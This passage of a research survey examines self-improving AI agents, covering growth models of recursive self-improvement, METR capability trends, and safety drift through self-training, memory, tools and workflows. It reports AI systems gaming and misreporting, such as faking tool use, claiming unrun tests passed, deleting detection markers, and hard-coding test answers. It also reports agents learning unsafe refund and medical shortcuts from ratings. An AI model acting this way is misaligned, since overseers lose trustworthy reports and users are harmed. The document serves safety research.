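It isn't surprising that all 138 faulty variants were rejected. The researchers counted a variant as faulty only if it gave a different result from the original operator on at least one test input, and the second version was correct, so it was almost certain to disagree with the faulty one somewhere. The test with the same bug in both versions is more informative. Agreement alone accepted 129 faulty variants, and adding conservation laws reduced that to 10. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model makes the same mistake twice when it writes an operator from scratch.

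The judging model accepted no faulty variants and rejected only one more correct operator than Chuang and colleagues' method, yet they call the model unusable as an acceptance rule. Their method's clearer advantage is that anyone can rerun its checks and get the same result.

An operator can also correctly calculate something that doesn't answer the question. In a sample of 150 generated questions, at least two of the three human reviewers agreed that the expression faithfully answered the question in 89% of cases. In the other 11%, the agent had not answered the question, even if its arithmetic was correct.

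The method suits sums and counts because two correct programs must give the same number and the parts must add up to the whole. It might also work for file conversion, where converting a file to another format and back should return the original. It has gaps even with transactions. The operator that the agent most often needed would find the most common value, such as the country with the most buyers, but the agent could not add it because no conservation law applies. The agent also rejected a correct operator for averages because the model had supplied a false law, that the buyers' averages should add up to the shop's total.

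Two good replies to a customer complaint can differ in every sentence, and neither has to contain a calculation that the system could check. The system could compare their meanings, but it would need a model to judge whether they match, and two replies can state the same wrong policy.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

A system that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep a change that raises the score in some unintended way. Researchers call this reward hacking. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear case in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test command and its supposed results as ordinary text, then reported that all the tests had passed when it had run none of them. The researchers asked the machine to develop an agent that didn't do this.

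To detect when a model was only pretending to use tools, researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used one. If the model copied those markers into its own text, it was faking. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still pretend to use tools, but the check could no longer detect it.

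Gaming occurred even though the checking code was hidden from the agents, and it was more frequent when they could see the code. Hiding a test therefore helps but isn't enough. The edit's comments describe it as a switch to a more structured record format, so it doesn't look like sabotage. Whatever the model's reason for the edit, the higher score alone would have led the system to rank this agent above the honest one.

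A system can also game a test without altering it. In *SpecBench*, an agent assigned to write a C compiler instead used an existing compiler to get the results of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare, and that features that failed to work together were much more common. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that found the published fix for a bug and copied it, which passed the tests without showing that the agents could repair the bug themselves.

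Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar problems in the published records of self-improving systems. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to search each round's code changes for edits that made scores or records unreliable or broke other rules, such as limits on access. It flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. Many flagged edits survived selection. The final best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents, some dating from the first ten rounds.

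These figures are rough. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag a round of ten harmless edits about half the time. Ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms, since the planted harmless ones resembled tampering. The flagged edits also include more than cheating. The agents could not reach the program that set the official Hyperagents scores, so many of these edits probably had no effect on those scores. The audit is good evidence that questionable edits accumulate when nobody removes them, but weak evidence of how much they inflated the results.

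Gaming can decline as a system improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that it declined over successive versions of AIDE², the agent that made seven improvements to its own code. The researchers measured gaming on 38 held-out combinations of task and setup, all of which involved writing fast code for graphics processors. The score that AIDE² used to select its versions did not measure gaming, so the acceptance test would not have prevented an increase.

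## Whether the improvements compound

A system can pass an honest acceptance test every month without its improvements compounding. If it gains one point a month for a year, the twelfth improvement takes as long as the first. Under the stricter condition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), each version must help build a next version that is better at improving, so that a similar gain takes less work or the same resources bring a bigger gain. This must continue from one version to the next. A more able system does better research on itself, but the remaining improvements are harder because it has already made the easiest ones.

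### The growth model

To compare the two effects, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its standard form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is ability, on a scale where doubling means something. A test score won't do, because a score of 60% can't double. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally able model. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
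- The growth rate is the proportional increase in A per unit of time, such as 5% a month.
- R is research effort, meaning all the work that goes into improving the system, whether people or AI systems do it.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly growth responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.41 times the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
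- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of ability halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If people supply all the effort and their number stays fixed, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Most industries seem to work this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady growth has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

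If the system supplies the effort, R rises with A. The simplest assumption is that a system twice as able does twice as much research, so A can take the place of R:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, ability doubles at regular intervals.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If λ − β is 0.5, that doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 months. If λ − β is −1, the first doubling halves the growth rate, so the next one takes two months.

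| Doubling | Months if λ − β = 0.5 | Months if λ − β = 0 | Months if λ − β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| 4th | 0.35 | 1 | 8 |
| 5th | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |
| First ten together | 3.3 | 10 | 1,023 |

In the first case, the total never passes 3.4 months, no matter how many doublings one adds, so the equation predicts infinite ability before the end of the fourth month. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this outcome.

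No real process can follow that curve forever. The equation assumes that λ and β stay constant and that research effort can rise without limit, but a real system has a finite number of processors and its experiments take time. These limits might still take effect too late to help anyone trying to keep up with the system, because in this case ten doublings, which make it about 1,000 times as able, take 3.3 months.

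In the last case, the system keeps improving by the same amount every month, and its log would contain a steady series of accepted changes. That log would be evidence of improvement but not of compounding.

### What flattens the curve in a running system

Most of the systems that researchers have built keep their base model frozen and change only the scaffold. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a similar problem in AI training, where progress depends on two components and AI improves only one:

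1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the base model (A₁) and the scaffold (A₂) both start at 1, so that A is 0.5. Doubling the quality of the scaffold raises A to 0.67, a gain of a third. Doubling it again raises A to 0.80, a gain of a fifth. Even a perfect scaffold could only raise A to 1, double its starting value. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how a system could improve quickly at first and then stall, a pattern the researchers call a "growth spurt".

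Fixed computing power limits R. An agent with one graphics processor can do more research only by using that processor better. If a new version makes better edits but spends twice as long thinking about each one, some of the gain disappears.

Slow experiments limit how much a smarter system can speed up self-improvement. Suppose each round takes ten hours, one to write a change and nine to test it. A system that wrote changes instantly would still need nine hours per round. To improve much faster, it would have to find a faster test or choose changes that succeed more often.

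A weak acceptance test becomes a bigger problem as the system improves. Once the system has made the large gains, the remaining ones are harder to distinguish from luck. Random error in a test shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. This has the same effect as a higher β, because each further improvement takes more testing to confirm, even if the system finds good changes as easily as before.

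A laboratory can get around some of these limits by training a new base model, which raises A₁, and by hiring people, buying chips and collecting data. Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more of these things. A laboratory's progress can therefore accelerate even when β exceeds λ, as long as its resources grow fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside resources such as staff and training compute.

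A running agent can benefit from a laboratory's work when someone gives it a newer model. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved more tasks with a newer model made by people at Anthropic.

### The case for strong returns

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for strong returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using human evolution as evidence. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do vastly more, and Yudkowsky sees no sign that the gains from better brains were tapering off. Natural selection produced these gains blindly, and smarter apes did not make selection better at improving brains. An AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning itself as its intelligence increased.

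Yudkowsky claims that roughly constant effort produced growth that did not slow. In the growth equation, that would put β near or below zero, and any positive λ would then bring acceleration. But Yudkowsky offers no numerical estimate of either, and neither can be estimated from the evolutionary record, because nobody has a scale for measuring how many times as able a human is as a chimpanzee. Culture also accounts for some of the growth, since people today can do far more than people with much the same brains could 10,000 years ago. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that writing, printing and digital networks let people preserve and share what they learn.

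Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued more narrowly in 2025 that once AI can do all the research that goes into AI software, better software could speed up further software progress even without more chips. Progress would accelerate if the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, is above 1, and slow down if it is below 1.

A follow-up forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates also fell on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above 1.

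These ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell which produced the progress. A reader of the forecast by Davidson and Houlden complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. Progress would accelerate if r were 1.2 but not if it were 0.8, and we can't tell those values apart with present data.

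### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share the same chips, most might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

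How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose both start at 1, and AI makes labour unlimited while computing power stays fixed. Research effort can then at most double if ρ is −1, rise about 100-fold if ρ is −0.15, and grow without limit if ρ is zero or higher.

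Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this trade-off with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and found that labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models. The first result would permit a software-driven acceleration and the second would probably prevent one, so the study doesn't settle the question.

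Computing power may also matter at a later stage, because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. Such a method would achieve little until someone built the machines to use it. Cunningham and colleagues report good evidence that past progress has followed this pattern, but they also suggest that researchers may have developed such methods because their companies kept buying more chips. An AI limited to a fixed number of chips might look for methods that get more out of small experiments, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

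### METR's calculation

Tom Cunningham, the lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper makes a rough calculation of whether progress is now accelerating on its own. It multiplies three quantities, and acceleration requires a result above 1:

r × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from algorithmic efficiency)

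Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They put the third quantity at about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate, those seven points would have to more than triple research effort, or raise it by more than about 15% per point.

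Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that brought little or no clear productivity gain. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would not quite double research effort, so each round of progress would be weaker than the last.

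Even 9% is probably too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and a company whose engineers work four times as fast doesn't necessarily do four times as much research. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the survey's 9%. Faster growth in research effort would lower r again, and there are signs of that too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

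Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calculation "very loose". They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They think nobody can yet rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", which seems fair given how uncertain the numbers are.

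These estimates are all for laboratories and whole industries. λ and β could be very different for a single running agent, and they probably depend on what the agent can change.

### What experiments show so far

The best experimental evidence for compounding comes from comparing an improver with its later version. In the MetaRSI experiment, the rewritten improver beat the original on the same budget, and the skill of Hyperagents' improvers transferred to a new kind of work. These results meet the first part of the condition in *From Grind to Grasp*.

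They don't meet the second part, which requires the gains to continue. Where researchers have followed a system for longer, progress has often levelled off. The sports-data agent stopped gaining well before its last version, and the household agent found only one useful edit to its weights. AIDE² made seven improvements in a row, but a count of accepted versions doesn't show whether the later ones took less work or brought larger gains.

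METR compared what AI agents and people achieve as spending rises on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

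The researchers compare this to picking apples from the low branches first. Agents quickly find the easy gains, and further searching adds very little. A running agent that could improve itself only in easy ways would slow down in the same way, and more computing power would not help much.

The evidence is limited, though. The agents' curve came from a single run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. The agents were also speeding up another program, not themselves. A system that improved itself might learn to find harder improvements, which this experiment could not have shown.

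### Where capability trends stand

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

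In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period studied, and about every 131 days since 2023. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

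Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability that helps to improve algorithms from the broad ability that most other work requires. They show that narrow ability could accelerate without broad ability. A running system with automatic tests might likewise compound its gains on work it can check while hardly improving at anything else.

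Results on real work are also less impressive than benchmark results. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the bug fixes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's measurements could still be right, since the companies' tasks are different and messier, but they are a poor guide to how much research an agent can take over.

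*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a model can appear to improve suddenly just because it has reached this range.

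### Why a rising trend does not reveal its cause

Every point on METR's chart is a model that a laboratory trained and released. The trend therefore reflects what companies achieved with more staff, more chips, better methods and any help from AI, rather than any system improving itself while in use.

The growth model shows why the trend can't separate these causes. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and a company triples its research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips. Ability will eventually triple every year too, even though AI contributes nothing to the research. Now suppose a system supplies all of its own research effort, again with λ equal to β. Its ability will also grow by a steady multiple each year, so the two cases look the same on a chart. They would differ only if the hiring and buying stopped, which would slow the company's progress but not the system's. The leading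 companies have kept expanding, so nobody has been able to observe this difference.

An accelerating trend is more suggestive of compounding, but it can also have ordinary causes. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, noted that the doubling time had fallen from about 7 months to about 3.5. It considered several explanations that do not require AI to be speeding up AI research. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, they were letting models use more computing power for each answer, and METR's coding tasks happened to match what the companies were working on hardest. The essay predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning ended. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that this slowdown has not happened yet.

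If λ exceeded β and AI supplied the effort, the doubling time would keep shrinking. METR tested for a curve of roughly that kind in models released between 2019 and March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted the data much better. That is evidence against strong compounding in those years, but that was before coding agents did much of the laboratories' work. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on one index since October 2025 as before. It thought AI had probably caused much of the increase, though it had no decisive evidence for this (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

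## Why a safety test of one version may not hold for the next

A safety evaluation describes the version of a system that the evaluators tested. Before releasing an agent, a developer might send it several hundred harmful requests and count how many it refuses. If the agent can't change, the result stays relevant until the next release. But an agent that saves a lesson every day is thirty versions away from the tested one after a month, and perhaps nobody has tested how any of those versions respond to harmful requests.

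The system's own acceptance test doesn't fill this gap, because it usually measures only whether a change makes the system better at its tasks. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that "capability evidence is not safety evidence".

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of what happens to agents between tests. The researchers compared agents before and after changes to their weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps in which an agent calls its model). They found harmful drift, which they call "misevolution", from all four kinds of change.

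### Self-training on harmless problems

To study changes to a model's weights, Shao and colleagues mainly used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. They tested four Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. After self-training, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in every model. Two models that had refused about a third of requests to write malware now refused 0.6% and 5.0%. They also repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so no single step would have stood out as harmful.

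The training problems contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow, so further training aimed only at solving tasks can overwrite it. To test this, they trained one original model directly on the correct solutions from its self-training. Its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under the original method. Training on harmless examples is therefore enough to make a model less safe. The process resembles the catastrophic forgetting seen in SEAL.

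SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, also became less safe after self-training. The share of 140 risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one task, it was asked to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. It refused before self-training but carried out the request afterwards.

Some of that increase reflects greater skill rather than less caution. In one task, the agent had to ask a question on what was really a phishing page. The trained agent pressed the dangerous button, while the original agent avoided it only because it gave up after clicking the text box.

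These models also had weak safeguards to begin with, but *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training by either of two methods, they refused about 70–75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. A high initial refusal rate evidently doesn't protect a model from this kind of decline, which is consistent with Irregular's demonstration that retraining can remove a refusal.

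### Memories of ordinary work

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write 160 pieces of malware. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced a successful attack, as scored by another model, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

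The strategies came from fixing bugs and made the agent better at that task. Its success rate on the 50 problems rose from 46% to 60%, so the memory would have passed an acceptance test based on those problems.

The agent with memory in this comparison also received a longer prompt, and the length alone might have weakened its refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out this explanation for a similar effect. They let agents on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, build memories from harmless web and household tasks. Unsafe behaviour then rose in all 21 combinations of model and safety benchmark. On one set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude. In a second experiment on the same tasks, GPT-4o reached 51% with memories but only 38% with ordinary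 instructions of the same length in their place.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to what such memories contain. A record of successful work shows how to do a task but rarely when to refuse one. A note on lighting a stove is harmless until somebody asks the agent to burn something dangerous. Giving the agent more of these notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

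Here too, some of the change came from improved skill. In 39% of the examined cases where Claude went from safe to unsafe in the household simulator, the main reason was that the memory had corrected the format of Claude's output, so a harmful task that used to fail now succeeded.

The rules for pruning an agent's memory may add to the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that selects memories only for task performance will gradually lose the ones that matter for safety. A warning that makes an agent stop looks like a failed task, so a rule that removes entries with low success rates could delete the warning and leave the agent no record that it existed.

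Truthfulness can decline as well as refusals. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compared self-training with memory in groups of agents that learned from one another. Memory reduced the agents' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules) more slowly than self-training did, but it reduced their truthfulness more sharply.

### How an agent learns a shortcut from its own successes

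Suppose a shop's customer-service agent counts a conversation as a success when the customer rates it at least 90 out of 100. It gives one customer a refund for a late parcel and gets a rating of 100. It tells another customer that a discount code has expired and gets a 5. The scaffold saves both results. When the next customer arrives, the agent sees from the saved results that only the refund succeeded, so it gives another refund and gets another high rating, which the scaffold also saves.

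Shao and colleagues gave agents this kind of memory. It recorded that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the shop's policy 2% of the time. When a new customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refunded the customer's latest order and cited the 99.5% success rate as its reason. The memory was accurate in that customers do like refunds, but the agent was told to aim for a high rating, and the rating left out what the refund cost the shop.

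In a medical version, the memory recorded low ratings from people the agent had sent to hospital for false alarms. When a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, the same model told them to rest and breathe deeply. Shao and colleagues point out that patients seriously harmed after false reassurance may never leave a rating, so a real memory could be lopsided in the same way.

The researchers tested seven models on 40 such cases, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance. None of the models made an unsafe decision without the memory. With it, in one run, GPT-5 made 14 unsafe decisions and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 39. However, the researchers wrote these memories by hand and made them extremely one-sided, so the cases show how such a memory affects an agent but not how often one forms.

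A second experiment let the memory form on its own. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent would have passed a safety test at round 50 and failed the same test at round 60. This was one run with a small test, but it shows that the decline need not be gradual.

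*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case design on 11 newer models, and ten of them did worse with memory. In the ten service cases, GPT-5.2 made no unsafe decisions without memory but made an unsafe decision in every case with it. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in both service and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any of the 40 cases, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but the comparison doesn't show why Claude avoided it.

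*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of steady decline. It tested agents on nine models over three rounds, giving them a memory that mixed sound and misleading advice. On average, the agents were misled about 76% of the time in the first round, 75% in the second and 80% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the figure rose from 72% to 88%. GPT-5's rose from 49% to 78% on the question-answering tasks. This suggests that bad feedback contributes more to the drift than memory growth alone.

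Memory accounted for only some of the failures in that study. Without a memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failure rate on question-answering fell from 67% to 27%. But on tasks that used tools, the two models that Xie and colleagues tested without a memory did about as badly as they had with one.

### Tools that carry a flaw forward

Shao and colleagues tested the tools agents write for themselves by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was the same job with a hidden danger. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive into a folder, and the second archive contained a file whose name pointed outside the folder. An agent that reused its simple unpacking tool on the second archive could overwrite a system file.

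Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of those cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent skipped a check when using a sound tool. A tool that is good enough for one job can also be dangerous in another. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

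Agents did worse with tools built from other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents running on six models to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 7.3%, while GPT-4o refused only one (0.27%). Shao and colleagues suggest that models assume code is safe unless something prompts them to doubt it. In the 2026 repeat, the newer models still accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects, and 24% to 56% of the tools they reused led to unsafe outcomes.

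The agents in these tests didn't become more careless over time, and they would probably have accepted the same malicious project on their first day. But once the tool is in the library, the agent can call it in every later task, and a safety test that ended before the agent installed the tool could not have found the flaw in it.

### A harmless-looking step

To improve the workflow, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. The initial workflow was a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds, the workflow made three separate attempts at each programming problem and then picked the best. The system's accuracy on practice problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

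The problem came from the step that picks the best answer, although nothing in the new workflow mentions safety or malware. In one case, the request was for a program to control computers that send spam. Two attempts only printed a message saying they had contacted the control server, while the third connected to it. The workflow picked the third because it was more complete.

The refusal rate may also have fallen because any code was selected over a refusal. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. The selection step could therefore account for nearly all of the decline, even if the model itself was as likely to refuse as before. This is only a rough check, because the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent.

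### How far the remedies restored safety

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave a self-trained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and make their own decisions. In the workflow's picking step, they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers.

| Change | Measure | Original | After the change | With the remedy |
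|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training (one 7B model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of bug fixes | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of customer ratings | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| New workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered most of a small loss, while the other remedies recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. Deleting the memory would restore the original behaviour completely, because the weights never changed, but the agent would lose what it had learned about fixing bugs.

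Warnings worked better against other people's malicious tools than against unsafe tools the agents made themselves. When the researchers told agents to refuse unsafe projects, Qwen3-235B's refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. Among the newer models, a similar reminder cut acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it barely affected Kimi K2. Claude's unsafe rate for self-made tools stayed at 40% despite the reminder. The models could apparently spot malicious code in other people's tools once they looked for it, but they couldn't spot the weaknesses in their own.

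Later work has tried to repair the memory. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading entries. On question-answering tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled 19% of the time in the first round, compared with 46% when it had only safety instructions. The agents could also search the web there, which may explain part of the gain. When users rewarded risky answers, GPT-5's rate still rose from 16% to 46% over three rounds. Zhao and colleagues added records of past refusals to the memory. This limited unsafe behaviour, but the agents also began refusing harmless work.

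A system can also add to its own defences. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, which writes small programs that check whether an agent's planned actions are dangerous. It keeps these programs in a library, reuses them and combines them with new ones. In all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, EVOLVE distinguished safe from unsafe behaviour better than four existing defences.

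Yet on average more than 20% of the safety tools it first wrote had vulnerabilities of their own. EVOLVE therefore has a separate agent audit each tool before it enters the library, and sends faulty ones back for repair. Auditing cut the share of risky programming tools from 44.8% to 8.2% with DeepSeek, and the share of risky finance tools from 15.9% to 1.9% with GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge these results, so the figures would not include flaws that neither the auditor nor the judge can recognise. Still, this is good evidence that a library can grow without keeping most of its bad tools, provided something other than the tool's author checks each one.

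### Whether the results apply to current products

These results may not apply to commercial products, because the experiments used research agents, many of them built on old models with weak safeguards. The workflow experiment began with a model that already complied with most malware requests. Commercial products may also have protections that none of the experiments included, such as filters that block harmful requests before they reach the model, or a rule that no refund goes out without a matching order.

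The objection is weaker for memory and tools. The coding agent refused nearly everything before it had a memory, and the failures recurred in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading commercial models at the time. But even GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score in the memory cases shows that models differ greatly. Today's products may therefore fail at different rates from those in these studies, but it would be a mistake to assume that they don't fail.

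Self-change doesn't always reduce safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes agents built on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Some rewrote the file that contains their basic instructions. The researchers gave one rewritten file to agents on four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, and on the weakest, successes fell from 16 to 10. About a third of the forum's most popular posts were about safety, so the agent probably picked up its caution there and might have learned something else on a different forum.

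To find out whether a current product's safety results still hold as it changes, testers would have to run the whole product, with its real memory, tools and filters, on realistic tasks for weeks. A control copy, prevented from changing itself, would do the same tasks, because the developer can also change the product by updating the model or a filter. The testers would save copies of the changing system at regular intervals and after unusual events, such as the first time it received a high rating for breaking a rule, and give every copy the same safety tests.

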